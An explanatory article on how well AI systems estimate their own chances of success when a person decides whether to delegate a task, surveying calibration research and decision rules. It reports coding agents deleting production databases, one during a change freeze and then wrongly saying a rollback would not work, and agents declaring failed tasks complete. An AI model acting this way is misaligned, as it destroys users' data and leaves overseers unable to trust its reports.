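# Asking an AI whether to delegate to it: how well AI systems judge their own competence

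## What does a principal need to know when it asks an AI whether to delegate?

Delegating to AI means letting an AI system carry out a task or make a decision that a person or organisation could have kept or given to someone else. The principal is whoever decides whether to delegate and bears the result. The AI system is increasingly an agent, meaning a language model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a code editor or a browser. A principal who doubts whether an agent is up to a job can ask it. The reply is a self-assessment, the system's own statement of how likely it is to succeed or to have succeeded. Research on agents' self-assessments is young. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, gathered 120 papers on uncertainty in language models and found almost no work on agents from before 2024.

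Suppose a manager at a small software company wants to move the customer database to a new server. The engineer who usually does this work is busy, but a coding agent has access to the code and the hosting account. The manager asks the agent whether it can do the migration tonight, unsupervised. The agent says it can and, when asked how likely it is to succeed, estimates 90%.

Even if that number is right, the manager needs to know more than the chance that this migration succeeds. One further question is how much harm a failure would do, which depends mostly on facts about the company, such as what its data is worth and whether it has a backup the agent cannot reach. Another is how likely someone is to notice a failure in time. A crash is obvious, but a migration that silently drops a column of invoices looks like a success until the end of the month. The manager also has to compare the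 agent with the alternative, since a 60% chance of success may be attractive if nobody else can do the job but foolish if the engineer gets it right 95% of the time.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, names several of these. Criticality is how severe the consequences of failure are, verifiability is how hard and costly it is to check the outcome, and reversibility is how far anyone can undo the effects. One of its examples of an irreversible act is deleting a database. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes rental-management software. In Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the founder, Jer Crane, attributes the loss to a single call to the company's cloud provider. The resulting outage lasted 30 hours,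 according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

### The decision rule

Let a successful migration be worth B, let a failed one cost L, and let keeping the task be worth h, which is whatever the manager expects on balance from the best alternative. If the agent succeeds with probability p, delegating is worth pB − (1 − p)L on average. That exceeds h when

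p > (h + L) / (B + L).

If B = 10, L = 30 and h = 4, in thousands of dollars, the threshold is 34/40, or 0.85. The agent's estimate of 0.90 is above that. If the estimate is correct, delegating is worth 9 − 3 = 6, which is 2 more than keeping the task. But if the true figure is 0.60, delegating is worth 6 − 12 = −6. The manager then loses 6 on average instead of gaining 4, even though the only error was in the agent's estimate.

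The figure for h also depends on a probability. If an engineer succeeds 95% of the time and their evening costs 4, h is 9.5 − 1.5 − 4 = 4. A manager who overestimates the engineer's chance of success may delegate to the agent too little, just as one who believes an overconfident agent may delegate too much.

Medicine has used this rule for decades. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) worked it out for a physician deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* explains that the threshold is the probability of disease at which treating and not treating have equal expected utility. The usual formula for it is 1/(1 + benefit/harm). This becomes the manager's formula when the benefit of delegating a task that succeeds is B − h and the harm of delegating one that fails is h + L. Pauker and Kassirer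 derived two thresholds, because a physician can also order a test before deciding. The manager's equivalent of a test is a trial run on a copy of the database, which makes most sense when p is near the threshold and the stakes are high enough to justify it.

Checking the work reduces L. Suppose the engineer reviews the migration before it goes live and catches nine failures in ten, and a failure caught in time does no harm beyond a wasted night. The expected loss from a failure drops from 30 to 3, and the threshold drops to 7/13, about 0.54. Even the 60% agent is now worth using, because delegating yields 6 − 1.2 = 4.8, compared with 4 for not delegating. That advantage is only 0.8, so delegating is no longer worthwhile if the burden of the review exceeds that amount.

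*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) builds a fuller model of this trade-off, in which a worker chooses whether to delegate and how hard to check. In the default case, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the human 75%. Unchecked delegation therefore makes the work worse, but a worker who catches half of the AI's errors and redoes those tasks succeeds about 78% of the time. If workers wrongly believe the AI succeeds 70% of the time, harmful delegation spreads to more types of worker. Believing it succeeds 60% of the time does less harm, because workers then do more by hand, which avoids some damage but also forgoes some gains. These results come from a model with chosen parameters, but they show that a five-point error can change what a sensible person does.

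Whether to delegate also depends on the stakes. *UpBench* (2025), a benchmark of labour-market tasks, compares the expected net value of AI working alone, AI with a human in the loop, and a human working alone. AI alone does best on low-value tasks, where extra accuracy adds little. As the value of the task rises, adding a human becomes worth the cost, and for very valuable or risky work a human alone does best. Tomašev and colleagues similarly conclude that on high-consequence tasks, the monitoring an AI requires can make a person the cheaper choice.

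### How to measure whether the answer is any good

The principal estimates everything in the rule except p, which the AI supplies. The AI's stated probability can be bad in several ways.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, so a calibrated system succeeds at 80% of the tasks it rates at 80%. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to tasks the system succeeds at than to tasks it fails. It is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Overconfidence is the mean stated probability minus the actual success rate, in percentage points, and most studies of current systems find it is positive.

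The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. It is the average, over all tasks, of the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower scores are better, and a system that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse, but a small example shows the difference. An AI says 90% for each of ten tasks and succeeds at five. It is overconfident by 40 points, so the principal subtracts 40 from every answer. The adjusted answers are all 50%, which is perfectly calibrated on average, but the principal still can't tell which five tasks to delegate. A second AI says 80% for five tasks and succeeds at four of them, and says 20% for the other five and succeeds at one. The last column below shows the principal's total payoff from following the rule on all ten tasks, assuming B = 10, L = 10 and h = 4, which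 puts the threshold at 0.70.

| Stated confidence | Overconfidence | AUROC | Brier score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | 40 points | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 50% on all ten, after the subtraction | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 40 |
| 80% on five, 20% on five | 0 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 50 |

The subtraction helps a good deal here because it stops the principal from delegating everything. But the principal then earns 40, the same as with no AI at all. Only the AI that can sort the tasks improves on that. Lin and colleagues illustrate the general point with a forecaster that always states the overall success rate. It is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't show which predictions are more likely to come true.

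An AI with good discrimination but poor calibration can also mislead a principal. Suppose an AI says 99% for every task it will complete and 95% for every task it will fail. Its AUROC is 1, but a principal who takes its numbers at face value will delegate every task. A principal with a record of past results can learn to delegate only when the AI's answer is above 97%. No threshold can separate the tasks if the AI gives the same number for all of them. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, did this on a 64-task probe. When set to always pick its likeliest next word, it stated exactly 0.50 before its first step on every task. Its overall success rate was about 20%.

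### Where the question comes from

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave the question its present form in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. Working at Anthropic with models of up to 52 billion parameters, they defined two quantities that later work still builds on. P(True) is the probability a model assigns to "true" when it is shown an answer it has proposed and asked whether that answer is true or false. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, without reference to any particular proposed answer.

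P(True) needed only a suitable prompt, and it worked better when the prompt included solved examples. P(IK) needed training. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, then trained the model to predict the fraction that were right, using an extra output added to the model. On new trivia questions, the largest model reached an AUROC of 0.864 and a Brier score of 0.151.

Results on other kinds of task were less consistent. After training on trivia alone, the model's P(IK) was even better at separating solvable from unsolvable problems in arithmetic than in trivia (AUROC 0.928), but its Brier score was worse, at 0.194. On Lambada, a test of completing passages from stories, the AUROC fell to 0.606 and the Brier score rose to 0.431, much worse than answering 50% every time, because the model's confidence was too low throughout. Adding Lambada and two other kinds of task to the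 training raised the Lambada AUROC to 0.853 and cut the Brier score to 0.108. This dependence on training is a problem for the manager, because a real job seldom resembles the tasks used to tune the AI's confidence.

Kadavath and colleagues also saw that P(IK) might mostly measure how hard a question is for any model. So they compared two models of equal size with different training data, on questions that only one of them got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only it got right and 0.408 on those only model B got right. Model B's averages were 0.477 on the questions only it got right and 0.409 on the others. Some of the signal was therefore about the model itself, but a gap of about six points is small.

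### When the principal asks, and about what

P(True) and P(IK) differ in timing, which matters for delegation. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, distinguish in-advance confidence, which a system states before it attempts the task, from after-the-fact confidence, which it states once it has an answer. A principal can use in-advance confidence to decide whether to delegate and after-the-fact confidence to decide whether to accept the work. After-the-fact confidence comes too late if the work itself can do the damage, as it did at PocketOS within nine seconds. Confidence stated during the work could help a principal decide when to step in.

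*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) adapts P(IK) to agents as P(IS), the probability that "I succeed", and makes it depend explicitly on the information available at the time. The assessor is a separate agent built on the same model as the one doing the work, so "self-assessment" is a slightly loose term. Before the work, the assessor can read the code but cannot run or change it. During the work it sees the steps so far, and afterwards it sees the finished patch. In the paper's opening example, a software engineer has a broken login service, and the patch for it fails. The estimated probability of success is 72% before any code is written, 78% midway and 92% on review of the finished patch. A reviewer instructed to hunt for bugs still gives 85%.

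More information can also change an estimate for good reasons. In Kadavath and colleagues' study, a model put its chance of knowing which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013 at 18% without the relevant encyclopaedia article and 78% with it. Similarly, a manager who asks an agent whether it can handle a migration should expect a different estimate depending on whether the agent has read the database schema.

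The scope of the claim matters just as much. "I am good at law" or "I can handle databases" is at best an average over an unstated mix of tasks. An agent that completes 85% of migrations across many companies may have a 60% chance at the one company with undocumented tables, and the principal can't tell this from the average. Barkan and colleagues therefore ask for a separate probability for each task. General claims are still useful because principals often grant a standing permission ("handle all our migrations from now on") before any particular job has come up. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) considers this case and adds that a more capable agent will run into different problems from those the principal would have faced. The right comparison is then between how well the principal would do on the problems it would face and how well the agent would do on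 the problems the agent would face, and a track record on the old mix of work covers only part of that.

At the other extreme, a claim can be too specific for the system to support. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* tests separately whether an agent can tell easy tasks from hard ones and whether it can tell good attempts at the same task from bad ones. On simulated household chores, untrained agents' confidence in the first few steps ranked different tasks well, with an AUROC of about 0.83. Before the first step, their confidence predicted which attempts at a given task would succeed no better than chance. These were small models, and the result may not hold for large ones. Still, a principal can reasonably ask an AI whether it usually does well at a certain kind of migration, and be more skeptical if it predicts that a particular run will succeed.

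### An honest answer can be wrong

An AI may sincerely report its best estimate of its own ability and still be wrong. It is therefore safer for a principal to consider the AI's sincerity separately from the accuracy of its estimate. Kadavath and colleagues group both under honesty, which they use as an umbrella term for truthfulness, calibration and self-knowledge as well as for not deceiving.

An experiment by Barkan and colleagues gives some reason to think that this happens. They offered models a series of coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Declining earned nothing, so a contract was worth accepting only if the chance of success was above 0.5. The models chose roughly as a rational agent would given the probabilities they stated, but they chose poorly because those probabilities were too high. A model that knowingly inflated its probabilities to win work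 would have had reason to decline more contracts than those probabilities implied. The evidence is not clear-cut, because several models started declining many more contracts after failures while barely lowering their stated probabilities, which Barkan and colleagues interpret as risk aversion.

Outside an experiment, the principal usually cannot tell which kind of error the AI has made. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025, during a freeze on changes, a coding agent from Replit deleted the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him that a rollback would not work. Lemkin recovered the data by hand, but was unsure whether the agent had made the answer up or had not known what it could restore.

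## How accurately do AI systems predict their own success?

Researchers can measure how accurately an AI predicts its own success, though it is hard to test whether its estimates are sincere. They ask the system for its probability of completing a task, let it attempt the task, and compare estimates with results over many tasks. In most such tests on coding work, systems overestimate their success rate, sometimes by 40 percentage points or more, and are only somewhat better than chance at telling which tasks they can do. The errors are smaller on some other kinds of work and for some recent models.

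### Before the work starts

Barkan and colleagues' first and simplest experiment used BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 short Python problems. They asked each model how likely it was to solve a given problem in a single attempt, warning that a later failure would be "a very costly mistake". In a separate session, the model wrote the code, and automated tests checked whether it worked. The models came from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families.

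Every model overestimated its success rate, but most tended to give higher probabilities to the problems they could solve than to those they couldn't, with an AUROC above 0.5. More capable models judged themselves better only in the Claude family, where overconfidence fell with each step up in general ability and the AUROC tended to rise. Most of the Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several of the Llama and GPT models, which showed no such trend.

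Barkan and colleagues had to switch off the models' hidden reasoning for this experiment, because a reasoning model can work out the whole program privately before it answers, and its estimate would then no longer be a prediction. Most people who delegate to these models leave reasoning on, so the exact figures may not apply to them.

Longer tasks avoid this problem because a model can't complete them while making its prediction. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared three models on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer terminal, such as configuring a server or repairing a code repository. The models were GLM-5.2, a large open model, and two small ones, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training for terminal work. Each model read the task description and estimated its probability of success five times, and the researchers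 averaged the estimates. Each model then attempted every task 32 times. This improves on most studies, which compare a predicted probability with a single success or failure.

| Model | Success, OpenThoughts-TBLite (100 tasks) | Overconfidence | Success, Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 harder tasks) | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 points | 62.3% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 points | 31.5% | 24 points |
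| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 points | 21.6% | 41 points |

All three models lowered their estimates on the harder benchmark, but by slightly less than their success rates fell. A single estimate can be of little use to a principal. On one task from that benchmark, which involved a web connection with token authentication, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both put their chance of success at 88%, but GLM-5.2 then succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

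GLM-5.2's smaller gap is less impressive than it looks. Its Brier score on the easier benchmark was 0.21. A forecaster that always answered 73%, GLM-5.2's overall success rate, would have scored about 0.20. By that measure, a principal who already had a good record of the model's results would have gained nothing by using its task-by-task estimates instead of the average, though a principal without such a record would still have learned something from them.

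### What overconfidence costs, and how some models reduced the cost

In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues measured the cost of these errors using coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They used 271 problems that every model had solved in earlier tests and 193 that every model had failed. Each model saw 512 sequences of nine contracts, covering every possible order of solvable and unsolvable problems. Half the contracts were solvable, so a model that accepted everything would break even, as would one that declined everything. A model that accepted only the solvable contracts would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

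The models could see all their earlier contracts and results, so they had a chance to learn from them. Their instructions also described accepting a contract and failing as a sign of overconfidence. GPT-4.1's stated probabilities and acceptance rate were almost the same at the ninth contract as at the first, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the contracts by the fifth, which is the ideal rate, and its profits rose. But it got no better at telling solvable problems from unsolvable ones, as measured by AUROC.

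It may seem odd that a model can earn more without judging better. Let a be the share of solvable contracts it accepts and b the share of unsolvable ones. Since half the contracts are of each kind, its average profit per contract is

(a − b) / 2.

A model that accepts every contract has a = b = 1 and earns nothing, however well its probabilities rank the contracts. If it instead accepts 65% of the solvable contracts and 35% of the unsolvable ones, it earns 15 cents per contract with the same ranking. Declining at random would not help, because a and b would fall together. Sonnet 3.5 could already rank contracts to some extent, and it began to profit when it stopped accepting nearly all of them. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 followed much the same pattern, with large gains in profit and only slight gains in AUROC. Claude Opus 4, a larger model, did worse than every Sonnet.

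No model fully corrected its predictions. At the ninth contract, all of them still predicted success more than half the time, after a run of contracts of which they could not complete half.

Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models' decisions made sense given the probabilities they stated. They grouped the contracts by how much money the model had at the time, and in each group looked for a cutoff probability above which the model accepted contracts and below which it declined them. Such cutoffs matched nearly all the decisions. They then used the cutoffs to estimate how much weight each model seemed to give to losses compared with gains. For example, a model that is indifferent between accepting and declining at a stated 70% chance of success treats losing a dollar as about 2.3 times as important as gaining one, since 0.7 × 1 = 0.3 × 2.3. All the models were risk-averse in this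 sense. These results support the finding that the models chose roughly rationally but did worse than they could have because their probabilities were inflated.

That conclusion remains in some doubt, because a model that accepts only contracts it rates above 70% may be averse to losses or may act on a lower probability than the one it states. Both would produce the same decisions. Either way, Sonnet 3.5's decisions with a dollar at stake were a better guide to its ability than the percentages it gave. A principal could likewise ask an agent to accept or decline a job under a stated penalty for failure. The experiment makes this look somewhat easier than it would be in practice, because problems that every model solves and problems that every model fails are easier to tell apart than the borderline cases a principal is likely to ask about.

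### During and after the work

An agent learns more about a task as it works, so its estimates should improve. In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent must fix a reported problem in a real code repository. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls. It estimated its chance of eventual success after every call and again after submitting its work.

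All ten models were overconfident, and only GPT-4o, the weakest at the tasks, became much less so as it worked. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Their AUROC, which measures how well their confidence separated successes from failures, rose at first because they quickly gained confidence on the tasks they would go on to solve. It then fell below its starting point as they slowly gained confidence on the tasks they would fail. For several of them, it recovered when they reviewed the submitted work. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling success from failure after the work than at the first step. The models with reasoning on did no better than the others. This is some evidence that the restriction on reasoning in the first experiment did not cause the overconfidence.

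Kaddour and colleagues studied the same question on 100 randomly sampled tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical fix changes about 100 lines across four files. The assessor was a separate agent built on the same model as the agent doing the work. The table gives the average estimate at each stage.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
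| Estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Estimate on the finished patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC on the finished patch | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

The models' estimates for finished patches exceed their success rates by 34 to 55 percentage points. Before starting work, Gemini 3 Pro puts its chance of success at 99% on average. That leaves almost no room to rate one task above another, so its AUROC is close to chance.

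All three models were slightly better at separating successes from failures before the work than after it, although the later assessor had seen the patch. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch distracts the assessor from how hard the task is. One task was to add a new dark-mode setting to a web browser. Beforehand, the assessor gave a 45% chance of success and pointed out that the agent would have to know the exact name of a setting without being able to look it up. After seeing a tidy patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. Prompting the assessor to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence but did not remove it.

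However, the AUROC figures are imprecise because they come from 100 tasks. The 95% interval for GPT-5.2-Codex runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude Opus 4.5, the intervals are 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67. These overlap so much that the apparent advantage of asking before the work could be due to chance, even though it appears in all three models. The overconfidence gaps, at 34 points or more, are far too large to be due to chance in a sample of this size.

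As the work went on, confidence fell, which brought the average estimate closer to the actual success rate. By the three-quarter mark, GPT-5.2-Codex was only 12 points too high and Claude Opus 4.5 was 10 points too low. But confidence fell on successful and failed runs alike. The average estimates for the two groups stayed within five points of each other throughout, and Claude's fell slightly further on the runs that succeeded (46 points) than on those that failed (38 points). A principal who stopped Claude's work whenever its confidence dropped would have been at least as likely to stop a run that would have succeeded as one that would have failed. Gemini 3 Pro was a partial exception. Its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 by the halfway point, although its estimates were still far too high.

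Confidence rose during the work in Barkan and colleagues' Sonnet models and fell in Kaddour and colleagues' agents. The studies differed in their models, their tasks and who made the estimate. In Barkan and colleagues' study, the working agent rated its own progress after each step. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, a fresh agent read the unfinished record, and a half-finished repair may well look worse to that agent than to the one with a plan for completing it. There is no single figure for how overconfident a model is. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate for the same 100 tasks was 17% at one point and 61% at another.

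An agent's confidence during a task may also predict failure partly because it tracks how long the run has lasted. Failing runs tend to last longer, so confidence that simply declines with time will seem to predict failure. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* tested this on simulated household chores. Over all the steps of a run, the confidence of an untrained 7-billion-parameter agent separated good from bad attempts at the same task with an AUROC of 0.65. A rule that used no information about the agent and just gave later steps less confidence scored 0.75.

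Kaddour and colleagues also report that, across all their models and methods, 62% of the estimates on failed tasks were at 70% or above, while only 11% of those on successful tasks were below 30%. A principal who relied on these estimates would rarely turn an agent down for a task it could do, but would often give it one it couldn't. This asymmetry adds little to the evidence of overconfidence, though. A forecaster that gave every task a high estimate would show an even larger asymmetry, because all its estimates on failed tasks would be high and none of those on successful tasks would be low.

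### Trivia, drawings and computer tasks

Most of this evidence comes from software engineering, where tests can show whether the work succeeded. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, tested chatbots on different material, including football results, the Oscars, hand-drawn sketches and trivia. Their models date from late 2023 to early 2025.

The sketches produced the most extreme result. Each chatbot saw five practice drawings with the correct answers, then had to identify 20 more. ChatGPT-4 predicted it would get 13.2 right and got 12.5, but afterwards estimated its score at 16.1. Gemini 1.5 Flash predicted 10.0, got 0.9 and afterwards estimated 14.4. Both models' estimates were therefore less accurate after the task than before it. Their ratings of individual guesses still had AUROCs of about 0.75, although Gemini's is based on very few correct answers.

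On 22 trivia questions with two options each, GPT-4o predicted it would get 17.1 right and got 13.8, while Gemini 1.5 Flash predicted 14.8 and got 9.8, fewer than the 11 that guessing would average. Claude Sonnet 3.5 underestimated its score, predicting 14.1 beforehand and estimating 15.1 afterwards, when it had got 16.2. The AUROCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.65.

AI systems estimated their average accuracy better when they were predicting events in the outside world. Over nine weeks of American football, ChatGPT-3.5 estimated that it would call 67.1% of games correctly and was right about 66.4%. Gemini estimated that it would pick 6.1 of nine Oscar winners, which matched its actual score. Both were only slightly better than chance at identifying which of their picks would be right, with AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.58. The samples were small and the questions simple, but they show that a system can estimate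 its overall success rate accurately and still be poor at predicting which individual answers will be correct.

Agents that operate a computer often declare a task done without giving a probability that they succeeded. *CURA* (2026) compared two of them on 361 tasks. The stronger, qwen3.7-plus, completed 80.3% of the tasks, and 80.7% of its claims of completion were true. The weaker, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, completed 31.3%, and 44.9% of its claims were true. When the stronger agent claimed completion, the task was less than half a point more likely to have been completed than its average task, so the claim gave almost no information about that particular task. The difference was nearly 14 points for the weaker agent, because it also declared failure 142 times, while the stronger agent never declared failure.

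An agent's claim to have completed a task is even less reliable when something goes wrong out of its sight. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) altered web pages and network responses to make tasks harder. Four of the six text-based agents declared nearly every altered task complete, but between 54% and 85% of those runs had failed. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged success message, and finished without checking the order's status. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 declared completion in only about 65% of runs, but more than half of those had also failed, so their claims were no more accurate than those of the best of the other four. The tasks were designed to trip agents up, so the failure rates are a poor guide to ordinary browsing. However, the runs show that an agent may accept a success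 message without checking it, and real software also produces misleading success messages.

### What the newest models do

AI systems improve quickly, and many of the models above are already old. Tests of more recent models cover a scattered mix of tasks, and their results conflict.

The study that comes closest to the question a person deciding whether to delegate would ask is from mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures from geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling within a session or two, with a probability for each. The model then worked on them for up to three weeks. After the researchers removed conjectures that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The average forecast was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions.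 The model solved nine, or 10.3%.

The AI was better at ranking the conjectures by how likely it was to settle them than at estimating the probabilities, with an AUROC of 0.714. It settled four of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. Someone with a limited budget would have done well to start with the conjectures it rated highest. But one argument settled two linked problems and another settled three, so the nine successes were not all independent, and the AUROC could easily have been quite different.

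The way the model chose its problems also favours overconfidence. Even if its estimates for all the open problems in the field were too high as often as too low, the problems it picked as promising would include an unusual number of overestimates, because the model is more likely to pick a problem when its estimate is too high. This can't explain the whole 51-point gap, but it applies whenever a principal asks "which of these jobs can you do?" instead of asking about one the principal has already chosen.

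A second mathematical test gives nearly the opposite result. *AutoformBench* (2026) has agents write advanced mathematics in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. When an agent finishes, it reports the problem solved or unsolved, and an independent grader checks the submission. Of 2,969 reports, 2,959 were correct, and all ten errors were false claims of success. GPT-6 Astra made two errors in 341 reports and Claude Opus 5 made none. The most likely explanation is that an agent working in Lean can run the checker itself, so its report reflects a test result and requires little judgement of its own ability. When an agent can run a good test of its work, its report that it has finished may be very reliable, even if its forecast beforehand was very unreliable.

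On questions with short answers, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy varies greatly between models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) had models answer questions as agents and rate their confidence. GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Almost all its ratings fell between 90% and 100%, so they were of little use to a principal trying to identify which answers were doubtful. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried among other material.

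*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) asked models to name the person who had written a given text. Claude Opus 5.5 was slightly underconfident, with an average confidence of 14.9% and an accuracy of 16.9%. GPT-6.1 Sol was overconfident by three points (13.9% confidence, 10.9% accuracy) and Gemini 4 Argon by about 7.5 (22.3% confidence, 14.8% accuracy). DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had an average confidence of 43% but was right only 5% of the time.

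*ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across bands of answers grouped by confidence, weighted by the number of answers in each band. The error was about 7 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5, 9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 34 for the cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 76% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.103, where lower is better. A constant forecast of 76% would have scored about 0.18, so the model's stated confidence was considerably useful for judging which answers to trust. GLM-5.2's forecasts for terminal tasks did not beat a constant forecast of its own success rate.

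A model that accurately predicts whether it will answer questions correctly may still misjudge its chances on long jobs. Predicting success on a question mostly requires the model to recognise whether it knows the answer, but a job that takes dozens of steps can fail because of a missing file, a misread instruction or a mistake the agent has yet to make. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tried three ways of getting agents to state their confidence. The estimates exceeded the success rate under all three, though they were still somewhat useful for ranking.

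Agents can also underestimate themselves. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents built on Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra to predict how long they would take on tasks ranging from exam questions to automated research. They mostly overestimated the time. An agent may therefore be too confident that it will finish a migration, yet still expect the work to take longer than it does.

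None of these tests requires GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon to estimate its chance of completing an agentic task before starting it, and no published study appears to have done so. The manager with a database to move would have to extrapolate from the results of older models on similar work or newer models on different work.

### How much of the overconfidence comes from the tests?

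Automated tests may reject good work, such as a patch that fixes the reported problem but fails because a hidden test expects a particular function name. In that case, the agent was right to be confident. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2-Codex estimated a 73% success rate and passed 35%, so wrongful rejections would explain the whole gap only if 38 of every 65 failed patches were good. The same calculation gives 34 of every 73 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 55 of every 78 for Gemini 3 Pro. Tests would have to be very bad to be wrong about roughly half to 70% of the patches they reject. A lower rate of wrongful rejection could still explain part of the gap, and would also lower the AUROC by labelling some justified confidence as a mistake. Overconfidence also appears without hidden tests, as in the sketches, which people graded, and the conjectures, where success meant a computer-checked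 proof or counterexample.

A more serious objection is that hard benchmarks can make models look overconfident. Researchers like them because easy benchmarks don't separate good models from each other, but a low success rate leaves far more room to guess too high than too low. A model that answered 75% for every task would be 50 points overconfident on a benchmark it passes 25% of the time and 20 points underconfident on work it completes 95% of the time. Oppenheimer made a similar point about his own study in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, telling Bittel that if the researchers had asked for the population of London, the chatbot would have looked it up and been perfectly calibrated.

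Difficulty can't fully explain overconfidence. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 points on tasks it completed almost three quarters of the time, and Claude Opus 5.5 was not overconfident when naming authors, even though it was usually wrong. Still, a gap measured on hard tasks may not apply to easier ones. A principal who subtracts 40 points from an agent's estimate for a routine job, because that was the gap on a hard benchmark, may turn down an agent that would almost certainly have succeeded.

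The accuracy of a forecast also depends on the scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools and runs its commands. Suvarna and colleagues tried four scaffolds on the easier terminal benchmark. GLM-5.2's average score ranged from 73% to 84%, and Qwen3.5-9B's from 25% to 43%. The models made their forecasts from the task description alone, without knowing which scaffold they would use. GLM-5.2's average forecast was about 86%, close to its score with its best scaffold, while Qwen3.5-9B's was about 80%, about 55 points above its score with its worst. A manager who asks a chatbot whether a separate agent can handle a migration is asking for the same kind of forecast, and should at least describe the tools and access the agent will have.

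## Why do AI systems overstate some abilities and understate others?

The same kinds of AI agent that overestimate their ability to repair code also underestimate how quickly they can finish jobs. Much of the error probably comes from how developers train and test their models. Some common methods reward a model for answering even when it doesn't know the answer, or for sounding sure. Others leave it with a habit of adding disclaimers or with outdated information about what it can do.

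### Grading that gives nothing for "I don't know"

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues trace made-up answers, such as false birthdays, to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict a large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can't work out one it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, their analysis implies that a freshly pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. But a finished system doesn't have to answer every question. A program that used a database of facts and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else,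 would never make up a birthday. So they also had to explain why the second stage, post-training, doesn't teach models to say "I don't know" more often.

Kalai and colleagues attribute this to grading. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A model with probability p of being right scores p on average if it guesses and 0 if it abstains, so guessing scores higher on average whenever p is above zero. Even a random guess at a birthday, which is right about one time in 365, beats abstaining. They checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer with some invented details.

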